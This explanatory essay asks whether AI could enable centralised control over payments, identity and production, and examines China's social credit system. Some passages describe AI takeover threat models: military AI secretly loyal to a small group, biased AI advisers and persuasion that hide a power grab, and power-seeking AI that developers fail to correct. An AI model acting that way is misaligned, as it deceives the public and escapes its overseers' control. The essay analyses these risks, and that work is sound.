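# AI and centralised control over commerce and compliance: the argument, the mechanisms it needs and the evidence

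## What people fear, and the terms needed to discuss it

Some people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will give a government, a company, a small group of people or an AI system the power to decide who may buy, sell and hold an account, anywhere in the world. For example, a customer might try to pay for groceries with her phone. She has enough money, but a computer checks her identity, finds a restriction against her name and refuses the sale. No cashier or bank clerk made the decision, so she has nobody to argue with, and every other shop uses the same system.

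People who worry about this scene disagree about who would run the computer, what it would control and how much AI has to do with it.

### What stands behind a refused payment

Parts of the scene already exist. Banks refuse payments every day, and the law obliges them to refuse some. Banks and certain other businesses must carry out anti-money-laundering (AML) checks, which means identifying their customers, watching transactions and reporting suspicious ones. Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with named people, firms or countries. Both are part of compliance, which means doing what laws, regulations or contract terms require and being able to show it. A customer who has done nothing wrong can still fail a check because she lacks the right record.

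A machine that applies a rule to a person has to identify that person. A digital identity is an electronic credential that proves who a person or company is. The machine also has to apply the rule to the person's money. For this, critics point to central bank digital currency (CBDC), digital money that is a direct claim on a central bank, whereas the balance in an ordinary bank account is a claim on a commercial bank. They fear that a central bank could issue a CBDC as programmable money, which carries its own rules on who can spend it, where and when.

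A chokepoint is a service or supplier that much trade depends on and that few parties can replace, such as a payment network or a chip maker. AI has its own chokepoints. Stead and Hobbs note in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

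The last term is "AI agent", which means an AI system that takes actions, such as making payments or placing orders, over many steps with little human input. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in online organisations that run partly on software, raises the concern that no one in particular is accountable for the decisions such systems make. It also says that agents could strengthen hierarchy or support wider participation, depending on their design.

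A controller (whoever would hold the control) might have two distinct powers. The power to exclude is the ability to decide who may buy, sell, be paid or hold an account. The power to direct is the ability to decide what is produced, by whom and at what price. Either power can exist without the other. A state that freezes a dissident's account excludes him without telling any factory what to make, and a supermarket's head office can choose the stock of every branch without barring any shoppers.

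### Digital identity, digital money and the end of cash

The version of the fear common in newsletters and on campaign sites joins digital identity, CBDCs and the disappearance of cash into one system. *The Authentication Layer*, by the newsletter writer stylman, starts from a friend's challenge to name one thing digital identity would let a government do that it cannot already. The article's answer is that digital identity makes a CBDC workable, because rules on spending need a verified person behind every transaction.

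Most of the essay, though, is about the effort that enforcement takes, which automation removes. The police can already break into a house, but they need an investigation, a warrant and officers' time, and this protects anyone the authorities do not think worth the trouble. With automation, "Code restricts transactions based on compliance status," stylman writes, and no official has to act. The other worry is that separate records would be linked. Banks, doctors and licensing offices now keep their own, and a single credential would connect them and let its issuer revoke access to all of them at once. The essay cites a forerunner, the vaccine card that New York's rules required for entry to stylman's own taproom in 2021. As evidence of official intent, it cites a remark on CBDCs by Agustín Carstens, the former head of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

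*AI and the Cashless Society*, a March 2026 appeal by the American campaigner Tom DeWeese, puts more weight on cash. Notes and coins let people keep a reserve at home, pay for an odd job or give birthday money without involving an institution. Once they are gone, DeWeese writes, "Every transaction can be blocked by a non-elected government bureaucrat." He connects AI to this fear through employment. If machines take people's jobs and the state replaces wages with a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, people's income as well as their spending would depend on the controller.

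For stylman, that controller is government, pushed by the BIS and the United Nations. DeWeese adds banks and corporations. Both mainly fear the power to exclude, and neither account needs much AI, since a database and a simple rule could turn the customer away. On stylman's argument, automation would let the state do this to everybody at once and at almost no cost.

The fear also has a religious form. In chapter 13 of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, a beast makes everyone, rich and poor, take a mark on the right hand or forehead, so that "no man might buy or sell, save he that had the mark". In *CBDC*, another newsletter essay, resilienciero reads the verse as a description of systems now under construction: an identifier, a ledger and a transaction that both must approve. In this reading, the BIS controls the system from above any national government, and privately issued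 digital dollars are part of the same project. Others pose the link as a question, as the American group Endtime Ministries did in June 2026 with *Is a Central Bank Digital Currency the Mark of the Beast?* The prophecy gives believers a reason to expect such a system regardless of any forecast about technology, but readers who do not share the belief can still ask whether the identifier, the ledger and the approval step exist.

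### A small group with a very large workforce

People who work on AI safety, which aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, start with labour. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Researchers at the organisation Forethought share this concern.

The argument starts from the observation that large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Workers want wages and reasons to take part, and they can refuse. A group whose workforce consisted of AI systems would not face that check, and if only a few groups controlled the best systems, others would not share the advantage. A developer whose AI could do AI research might then pull far ahead of its rivals, because each improved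 system would help to build the next. 80,000 Hours sees several ways such a group could gain political control. It might seize an institution outright, for instance through military AI that is secretly loyal to it. It might grow so rich that governments relied on its taxes and no longer needed their citizens' work. In the process, it could use biased AI advisers or tailored persuasion to make it harder for other people to see what was happening.

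An invented scenario in the guide shows how this would affect commerce. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government, afraid of China, places all American AI development under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal tax and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. By 2035 the council decides which technologies get developed, where resources go and which countries receive AI assistance, and the executives steer it through risk assessments and recommendations drafted by their own systems. The power they gain is mostly the power to direct development and resources. Ordinary people lose access to the most advanced AI, but they go on shopping and nobody has a payment refused.

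In this version, the controller is a small group inside an AI company, a government, or both. 80,000 Hours considers a takeover by power-seeking AI systems an even more pressing problem, and thinks some of the same dynamics could help either kind of controller. It also grants that none of this is inevitable. AI may not speed up AI research very much, competition may keep good models available to everyone, and people who hold power now will fight to keep it. Some concentration might even lower other risks, since a developer without rivals would have less reason to skimp on safety.

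Stead and Hobbs give a stricter definition. They count a case as extreme only if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that merely dominates its market doesn't meet this definition, but one of their examples is still close to control over commerce. An actor that controlled AI services on which governments and whole industries depended could dictate terms to them, because losing the services would be ruinous. That is a power to exclude firms and states, whereas the popular writers mostly have the exclusion of individuals in mind.

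### A headquarters that knows enough

Some economists argue that AI could favour central control even if nobody has bad intentions. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to write down. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) contend that sufficiently powerful AI weakens this objection, because it can record knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and process far more of it at once. They say this makes central control "more feasible and more efficient".

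Their controller is a "headquarters". In the simplest case this is the head office of a café chain, which takes over decisions that branch managers used to make. Their reasoning extends to industries and entire economies, and they predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. All of this concerns the power to direct, and a headquarters of this kind has no particular interest in stopping customers from buying.

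The idea predates the current AI systems. In *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy*, Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) argued that when information collects in one place, authority tends to follow, and that inequality and corruption may come with it. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's 2025 paper, Goldfarb accepts that transformative AI could centralise power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list forces that work against centralisation, including rare situations on which machines have little data, delays in communication, and laws or preferences that keep people in charge of certain decisions. They expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. They also warn that economic centralisation can lead to political centralisation, so on their account managers looking for lower costs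 could bring about control over society even if nobody wanted it.

### How AI-risk experts rank the concentration of power

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI, including the centralisation of power. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. Participants needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial publications.

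On severity, experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and for power centralisation 80 did. Each spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above 100 billion dollars or a lasting authoritarian lock-in. The five risks with the highest average severity, on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, came out like this:

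| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 |
| Competitive dynamics among developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 |

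Power centralisation ranked fourth, but only two hundredths of a point behind first, so its rank means little. The estimates under a second scenario, in which governments and companies take pragmatic and cost-effective precautions, are more informative. Experts still gave power centralisation an 11% chance of catastrophe there, and it was one of only five risks to stay above 10%. One participant's explanation was that the organisations that develop AI are often also the best placed to benefit from it. In a separate question, where every expert chose three worries from the full list, 23.5% picked power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

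The percentages are averages of the panellists' personal beliefs. Saeri and colleagues note that the panellists are specialists with no tested record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers, and that 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say the bank did not influence the results.

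The wording of the category matters more than any of this for the fear of being refused a purchase. Experts were rating a concentration of "power and resources" that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, which covers much more than control over who may trade. The paper includes five sample comments on the category. One expert cites the ten largest companies' 38% share of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The others write about the gap between rich and poor countries, AI wealth driving up the price of land and housing, big developers squeezing out small ones, and AI corporations selling data to governments for surveillance. None of the five mentions payments, bank accounts or identity checks.

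## The argument, premise by premise

Power can become dangerously concentrated without anyone refusing a payment, so control over commerce needs its own definition. A controller has control over commerce if it holds the power to exclude or the power to direct over most of the trade that people depend on, and if those people can neither take their business elsewhere nor overturn its decisions. A shop that bans a rude customer has the power to exclude him, but it doesn't control commerce because he can go to another shop.

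### What control is and what it resembles

"Power" here means roughly what the German sociologist Max Weber meant by it. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined it as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Stead and Hobbs base their definition on his. Weber used a separate term, "imperative control", for commands that people obey. An automatic refusal is closer to his idea of power than to command, because the sale fails without the customer at the till having to obey anything.

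Surveillance, regulation, market power and planning all resemble control over commerce. Surveillance alone doesn't stop purchases. If a bank records every purchase and passes the records to the police, its customers lose their privacy but can still buy things. Regulation does stop some purchases. A food inspector can close a restaurant, but she applies a published rule, the owner can appeal and the legislature can change the rule. Regulation can be very strict, and even a mild rule can be part of a system of control if nobody can challenge it.

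A company with market power can set terms its customers dislike, but they can still leave. Market power comes closer to control as leaving gets harder, with no sharp line between the two. Planning means deciding in advance what to produce, which is a use of the power to direct. Every large firm and many governments plan. Planning becomes control over commerce only when it covers most of what people depend on, producers can't refuse and nobody can overturn the plan.

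A controller might also hold a power that it never uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes neorepublicanism, a school of thought which holds that unused power still makes people unfree. On this view, an enslaved person with a lenient owner is unfree because the owner could interfere at any moment. By the same reasoning, a government that could freeze any account for any reason would have control as soon as it gained that ability, even if it never froze one.

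Taken literally, this makes far too much count as control. The philosopher Keith Dowding pointed out that some coalition of other people could always stop a given person from doing what she wants. All the banks in a country could agree tomorrow to refuse one customer, but she isn't under their control today. The philosopher Frank Lovett answers that a group counts only if its members have already solved the problem of acting together, or are about to. The encyclopedia's example is a homeless man who enters an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. Any diner who wants him out can expect the other diners and the staff to help.

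Shared systems therefore matter a great deal for payments. If fifty banks must follow the same list, whoever edits it can exclude a customer from all of them. Banks with separate records could still all refuse her, but somebody would have to persuade each one.

### Ration books, company stores and licences

British rationing during the Second World War shows how the definition works. Shoppers needed coupons as well as money to buy meat, butter or sugar, and they had to register with particular shops. The government also fixed prices and allocated supplies. It therefore had a strong power to direct. It also had the means to create a power to exclude, since nobody could legally buy rationed food without a ration book. But it gave a book to almost everyone, because the aim was to share out scarce goods. People could also buy unrationed food, grow vegetables or use the black market, and Parliament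 could end the scheme. Rationing was therefore planning and regulation, but the same system under a government that nobody could remove would come much closer to control.

Some American mining companies once paid part of their workers' wages in scrip, private tokens that only the company's own store accepted. Often the company owned the houses too, so a miner who fell out with the manager could lose his job, his home and his credit on the same day. The company could control commerce within the town using only a ledger and a store clerk. Scrip resembled programmable money because it restricted where its holder could spend it. But the company's control stopped at the edge of town, and a miner who could afford to leave was free of it.

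A medical licence is a weaker case. A licensing board can bar a doctor from practising, but she can still buy groceries, hold a bank account and take another job, and she can challenge the decision in court. Licensing would become control if people needed permission from the same office for every occupation and could not appeal its decisions.

In all these cases, the technology matters less than how much of a person's life the power covers, whether she can leave and whether anyone can overrule the decision.

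### The eight premises

The argument needs the following premises to get from these local or limited arrangements to the scene in which a computer can refuse anyone, anywhere.

1. Trade runs through accounts tied to identified people and firms, and someone can join the records about them. Otherwise a machine doesn't know whom to refuse.
2. Machines can judge compliance cheaply and accurately enough. How accurate they must be depends on the controller, since one that doesn't mind punishing innocent people can accept many mistakes.
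3. Money or accounts refuse automatically, so that a judgement stops a payment without anybody stepping in.
4. The refusal reaches across borders and leaves no usable way round it, such as cash, barter, a friend's account or a foreign bank.
5. The centre knows enough to direct production. Only the power to direct needs this premise.
6. The control runs without many willing people. Clerks, engineers, soldiers and police can otherwise refuse to take part.
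7. No rival supplier offers an alternative, for example another payment network or another AI developer.
8. No court, legislature or rival state stops it.

The power to exclude everyone in the world requires all of these except the knowledge to direct production, but other versions of the fear require less.

| Premise | Excluding people worldwide | Excluding people in one country | Directing an economy |
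|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identified accounts, joined records | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 2. Cheap machine judgement | Needed | Needed, unless officials do the work | Not needed |
| 3. Automatic refusal | Needed | Needed, unless officials do the work | Not needed |
| 4. Reach, and no way round | Needed | Needed inside the border only | Needed only to stop trade outside the plan |
| 5. Knowledge to direct production | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
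| 6. Few willing people | Needed | Not needed if the state has enough loyal staff | Needed by a small group |
| 7. No rival supplier | Needed | Needed inside the border, where the state can ban rivals | Needed |
| 8. No court, legislature or rival state | Needed | Only domestic institutions matter much | Needed |

A national system is easier to build. A government can require its own form of identity, license every bank and make competing payment services illegal. It doesn't need foreign banks to cooperate as long as its citizens can't easily use them, and other states may have little reason to interfere. If the government already employs enough loyal officials, it could also do without cheap automation, though at a higher cost.

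The popular essays on digital identity and money rely most on the first four premises. Stylman argues that the danger is new because the system saves officials effort, so that essay also depends on control being possible without many willing people. DeWeese's concern with cash belongs to premise 4, because cash is the most familiar way to get around a refusal. The religious version requires the most, because the beast in Revelation marks everyone. A system that stopped at one country's border, or that a rival state could resist, would not fit the prophecy.

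80,000 Hours' scenario about the company Apex AI depends on different premises. Its executives need the knowledge to direct development, a workforce of AI systems, a lead over rivals and weak outside checks. They don't need identity checks or programmable money. The scenario in which AI companies dictate terms to dependent industries requires even fewer premises. A provider with a few thousand large customers knows who they are and can switch off their service, so it doesn't need cheap mass screening. Its ability to dictate terms depends on whether those customers have another supplier and whether a government would step in.

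The kind of headquarters Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe depends mainly on having the knowledge to direct production. A café chain can centralise its decisions while courts, rivals and willing staff all remain in place. The premises about courts, rivals and staff are needed only when the headquarters directs a whole economy and people can't escape it.

If the controller is itself an AI system, the argument needs a further premise, that the system seeks power against its developers' wishes and they fail to correct it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, treats this as a hard step. Governments, companies and financial institutions would probably monitor such a system, and its ability to get money, computers or human help would depend on its starting position and its competitors. Carlsmith also thinks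 the system could control automated factories and power grids more easily than ones that need human labour. If premise 6 holds, an AI controller would therefore benefit as well as a human one.

Some versions also require the control to last. The eight premises alone don't establish this, because a controller could satisfy all of them for a year and then lose power. The argument about AI workforces applies here too, since loyal AI systems could replace the generals, senior officials and company boards that might otherwise turn against a leader, as Stead and Hobbs point out. A permanent lead in AI could similarly protect a controller from rival countries and firms. If people also lost the ability to live without the controller's systems, they would be unable to leave even if they still had the right to.

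### Multiplying the probabilities

An argument with many necessary premises can be weak even when each one looks likely. Suppose that each of the seven premises behind worldwide exclusion has a probability of 0.8, and that they are independent, which means that learning whether one is true gives no information about the others. The probability that all seven are true is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.21.

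If each premise has a probability of 0.5, their combined probability is about 0.008. For the conclusion to have an even chance, each premise would need a probability of about 0.91. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probability of any premise.

If the argument for a national controller doesn't need the premise about willing people, the other six premises at 0.8 each multiply to about 0.26. The real increase would probably be larger, because several of those six are also easier to satisfy inside one country.

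Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the same inputs allow very different answers. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how to combine unreliable steps into reliable solutions, includes a proof of the limits. The chance that every step succeeds can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step. It also can't be lower than one minus the sum of the steps' chances of failure. With seven premises, the limits are as follows (a negative lower limit becomes zero):

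| Probability of each premise | All seven, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The upper limit applies when the premises are all true or all false together, and the lower limit when they conflict as much as possible.

### Why the premises may stand or fall together

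There are good reasons to expect some correlation between the premises. A state that issues a compulsory digital identity can also withdraw cash, outlaw competing payment services and require banks to use the identity, so one political victory would make several premises true. Likewise, a large lead over its rivals might give an AI developer the best machine judgement, the best economic planner and the largest artificial workforce, and leave it without a serious competitor.

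A made-up model shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a very capable and determined controller emerges. If it does, each premise has a probability of 0.9, and if it doesn't, each has a probability of 0.1. Each premise still has an overall probability of 0.5, but the chance that all seven are true is about 0.24, roughly thirty times as high as the 0.008 it would be if the premises were independent.

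*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a more extreme case, from a simulation of panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong about five times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 this happens about five times in 10,000, and with a correlation of 0.5 about 1.5 times in 100. The increase is so large because the event is so rare when errors are independent. For seven premises with a probability of 0.8 each, correlation can raise the probability that all are true at most about fourfold, from 0.21 to 0.8. Correlation matters most to someone who doubts every premise and concludes that the whole argument must be nearly impossible.

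Safeguards have the same problem. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that protections that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or institutions. For example, two payment companies offer little protection against exclusion if both must use the same bank network. It is therefore more useful to find out what the available alternatives depend on than to count them.

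But premises can also work against each other. If a controller began refusing payments on a large scale, its victims would have a strong reason to build alternatives, go to court or look for help abroad. Carlsmith describes this kind of response to AI systems that misbehave, where a serious incident leads to recalls, new laws or international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. Success with automatic refusal could then make rivals and courts less likely to stay passive. The direction of the correlation probably depends on speed, because a slow, visible build-up gives opponents time to organise and a sudden one may not.

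### The dispute over the "multiple-stage fallacy"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to the habit of making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) sets out Yudkowsky's objections and responds to them. One objection is that each step's probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and people rarely change their minds enough when they imagine this. Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. If Trump won the early stages, Silver's view of him would already have been wrong, so Silver should have thought him much more likely to win the later ones.

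Yudkowsky also objected that people overlook other routes to the same result, and that they prefer middling probabilities. Anyone who is reluctant to give any step a probability above 0.8 can reach a tiny overall probability just by adding steps, and a sceptic has a motive to add more.

Yudkowsky's other target was jefftk's own estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. jefftk replies that the probability for each step did assume the earlier steps had succeeded, that there was only one main route to revival, and that jefftk had wanted a favourable answer. jefftk also argues that breaking an estimate into steps makes a forecaster think about what has to go right. Businesses use this method to estimate how many people will complete every stage of a purchase, and jefftk says it works much better than guessing the total directly.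 But jefftk agrees that it is hard to imagine fully that the earlier steps have succeeded, and considers this a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

Carlsmith used the method to estimate the risk that power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. Multiplying the probabilities of six premises (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) gave about 5%. Low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to 40%. A year after publishing the report, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith calls the product a lower bound, since the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Carlsmith also warns that using very few premises can hide how much an argument assumes, and that detailed pictures of the future generally turn out wrong.

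Max Harms, also at MIRI, criticises the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who multiplied the probabilities of five stages to reach a 2.6% risk of AI catastrophe. The blogger responds that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all, and that each of the five numbers already assumed the earlier protections had failed. Harms replies that stating this assumption doesn't guarantee that the numbers reflect it. He also gives an example in which multiplication exaggerates danger. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, without thinking about any particular year, ends up with a 63% chance of extinction.

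Both sides are partly right about control over commerce. The number of premises is partly a matter of choice. Identified accounts, machine judgement and automatic refusal could form a single premise, "machines can refuse the payments of identified people". At 0.8 for each premise, combining them raises the product from 0.21 to 0.33, although nothing in the world has changed. A government with enough loyal officials can also exclude people without machines, so the product underestimates the total risk of exclusion. It is a better guide to the narrower claim that AI will make worldwide exclusion possible, because that claim depends on most of the premises.

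We also can't infer much about partial control from a low product. A system that shut a million people in one country out of banking would be a disaster for them, even though it would fall far short of the worldwide version. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that multiplying risk factors gives zero whenever any factor is zero, which is right only if the harm can't happen without that factor. For instance, the lack of a rival supplier matters less if the excluded person can still use cash.

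The hardest part of assessing the argument is judging each premise as if the others were true. Today's courts, for example, work where people can still use cash, banks compete and officials can refuse an order. Their record may be a poor guide to what judges could do if a controller already had the identity system, the payment system and a workforce that never disobeyed.

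## Identity and compliance records

A shopkeeper who takes cash from a stranger can't turn her away over an unpaid debt, because he doesn't know who she is. A machine that refused her for that reason would need a number unique to her, so that it didn't confuse her with someone of the same name. A device at the till would have to read that number, or recognise a card or phone linked to it. The machine would also need access to records that courts, tax offices and licensing boards now keep separately.

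China's social credit system is the closest existing case. Under it, government agencies record whether companies and people obey the law and pay what they owe, publish the names of serious offenders and restrict what those offenders may do. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, last updated in May 2022, found no single score for every citizen and no plan for one, although foreign accounts often describe such a score. The system mainly targets companies.

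### How one penalty travels

The Chinese state issues every business a Unified Social Credit Identifier (Lin and Milhaupt, 2023, *China's Corporate Social Credit System*). Agencies that file their records under this number can match them with each other's. If a local tax office finds that a building firm has hidden income, for example, other agencies can link that finding to their own records on the firm. China has largely finished assigning identifiers, according to MERICS, and for individuals it could use the identity numbers they already had.

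If the offence is serious, the tax office also puts the firm on a public list of major tax offenders. Officials now deliver the notice of listing together with instructions for getting off the list, according to *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* (刘, 2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua.

The listing then goes into the firm's social credit file. *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Schaefer, 2020), a report for a US congressional commission, counts at least 44 state agencies that contribute to these files. Once the listing is on file, other agencies can penalise the firm by refusing it approvals, inspecting it more often, or stopping it from borrowing or issuing shares. The blacklisting also covers the firm's legal representative (the person who acts for it in law) and whoever was directly responsible for the offence.

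Some months later the firm bids to build a school. The city's purchasing office looks it up, finds the listing and rejects the bid, and a bank turns down its loan application for the same reason. Neither has a dispute of its own with the firm. MERICS notes that in the past an offender had to deal with only one agency or court and could often carry on elsewhere.

To have its entry removed early, the firm must pay the tax, late fees and fines, and its listing must have been public for six months. It can then apply to the tax office that listed it, and the limits on finance and bidding end once the entry is removed. These terms come from *失信后缴清税款获信用修复 前九月超一千二百户失信主体恢复正常经营* (2026), a report in China's *Economic Daily* (经济日报). In the first nine months of 2026, tax offices removed 12,028 offenders from the list. Of these, 1,219 had paid a total of 1.355 billion yuan and applied early, and the rest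 had reached the end of their term.

The firm has lost public contracts and credit, but it can still build garages for private customers who don't look it up. Two practices could reduce this private work. Lin and Milhaupt report that companies must sometimes monitor the credit files of their suppliers and partners, and Schaefer found officials experimenting with schemes in which industry associations and large technology platforms also penalise blacklisted firms.

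### Getting off a list

"Credit repair" is the official term for clearing a bad record. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued general rules for it in November 2025, and they took effect on 1 April 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, a law firm's summary, sets out three levels of severity:

| Record | Typical causes | Time on public display |
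|---|---|---|
| Serious | Revoked licence, order to close, extremely large fine, blacklisting | 1 to 3 years |
| General | Large fine, confiscated gains | 3 months to 1 year |
| Minor | Warning, small fine, listing for irregular operations | Up to 3 months, or none |

Once the minimum period is over, a firm can apply to have its record taken down early if it has corrected the offence, met its obligations and publicly promised that its documents are genuine. It applies through a government website, Credit China, which passes the request to the authority responsible for the record and replies within 10 working days, or 20 in complex cases. A firm that submits false documents gets a new record, which stays up for three years. If a firm never applies, its record comes down when the maximum period ends.

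Individual authorities still set different periods. The tax offices' six months is shorter than the one-year minimum in the general rules for serious records. The national statistics bureau, which blacklists firms for serious statistical offences, is moving towards the general rules. From 1 December 2026 its listings will last one to three years instead of one year, and firms will have to wait a year instead of six months before applying for repair, according to *统计严重失信企业信用管理办法新修 专家称夯实诚信市场导向* (江, 2026). The bureau will also stop publishing personal details of the people who run the firms.

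Repair differs from appeal because a firm that thinks its penalty was wrong must still comply with it before applying for repair. Schaefer lists pressure to submit to unfair penalties as one of the system's risks for companies, and MERICS judged the legal safeguards against wrongful sanctions to be underdeveloped.

Repair does not destroy the record either. CMS explains that platforms must stop using and sharing a record after its removal, but *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), a comment piece in 经济日报, says that repair only changes a record's status from "unrepaired" to "repaired" and never deletes the history. Both can be true if the state keeps the record but no longer shows it to banks and purchasing offices, in which case a later government could use it again.

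### The list of people who ignore court judgments

The most important list for individuals is the one the Supreme People's Court has published online since 2013. It names people who refuse to comply with court rulings, mostly by not paying debts or fines, and shows part of their identity numbers. People on the list can't buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods (Cao, 2026, *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*). The ticket ban is fairly easy to apply because sellers already ask passengers for identification. A listed debtor can still buy vegetables at a market, where nobody asks for identification.

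Courts added 2.34 million entries to the list in 2025, about 117,000 fewer than in 2024, and removed 2.67 million through credit repair (經濟通, *《中國要聞》最高法：2025年新納入失信名單233.98萬人次，連續兩年下降*, 2026). These figures count listings, so a person listed twice appears twice. In the first nine months of 2026, the number of people newly listed was 1.04% lower than a year earlier, although the courts' enforcement caseload grew by about 10%, according to the Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026). The court attributes the fall in listings to a stricter distinction between debtors who won't pay and debtors who can't.

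Officials also present the list as a successful way to collect debts. By March 2026 they had counted 18.85 million debtors who paid under pressure from it, according to 环球网's *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* (2026). The count can't show how many would have paid anyway.

One debtor's case shows how people get round the restrictions. Gu, from Jiangsu province, bought air and rail tickets despite the ban and took 25 trips abroad. After the court froze his bank account, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. Every account belonged to an identified person, but the payment system recorded only who owned the cards, not that Gu was using them. He was eventually convicted, one of 4,461 people whom Chinese courts held criminally responsible for defying judgments in 2025.

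The blacklists cover few people. In the 28 cities the government chose as models, MERICS counted just over 700,000 blacklisted people and companies, equal to 0.5% of the population. Between 70% and 90% of the listings were for ignoring court judgments. Officials have nevertheless applied the idea of "credit" very broadly. In Inner Mongolia, they threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools with a compulsory Mandarin curriculum. The city of Anqing blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" after he posted a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. Neither case needed new technology, because officials already had a blacklist and could invent a new reason to use it.

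### Scores for people and scores for companies

Some cities tried to score their residents. By the time of the MERICS study, these pilots had either ended or become voluntary. The surviving ones offered small rewards, much like airline loyalty schemes, and central authorities had banned punishments for low scores. About 15% of people in Hangzhou had activated an account, 5% in Xiamen and 1.5% in Wuhu. Some of the more intrusive plans never took effect. Weihai decided to leave jaywalking and parking fines out of its scores, and Suzhou did not carry out its plan to penalise people for playing video games. Some of the confusion abroad arises because many people mistake Sesame Credit, a commercial rating run by the technology group Alibaba, for the government's system.

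The use of company compliance scores is growing in China. A national standard, GB/T 45255-2025, took effect on 1 June 2025 and gives local governments a common model for rating how well a firm complies with the law. *Comprehensive Score* (Zumholz, 2025) explains that the score combines penalties, blacklist entries, tax and environmental ratings and other records. Officials and banks use it as a warning sign, so a firm with a low score may face more inspections and find it harder to get public contracts, subsidies or loans, although the score doesn't trigger a punishment by itself. At least 16 provinces and cities had a working system in August 2025. Only Zhejiang and Tianjin regularly published the results, and in three places companies couldn't see their own scores.

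Zhejiang, a rich coastal province where Alibaba is based, published its scores early enough for Lin and Milhaupt to study them. They collected the scores, out of 1,000, of all 531 companies headquartered there and listed on China's domestic exchanges, as of 1 July 2021.

| Component | Points available | What changes the score | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 80 | Deductions if key managers are on a blacklist or have ignored a judgment | 99% |
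| Finance and taxation | 195 | Deductions for unpaid debts, taxes or social insurance | Above 96% |
| Governance | 90 | Deductions for accidents and poor inspection results | Above 96% |
| Compliance | 450 | Deductions for official penalties and crimes | Above 96% |
| Social responsibility | 185 | Additions for government awards, approved donations and volunteering | 38% |

Almost every firm did well on the four components that punish bad conduct, so most of the variation came from social responsibility, where firms start at zero and earn points.

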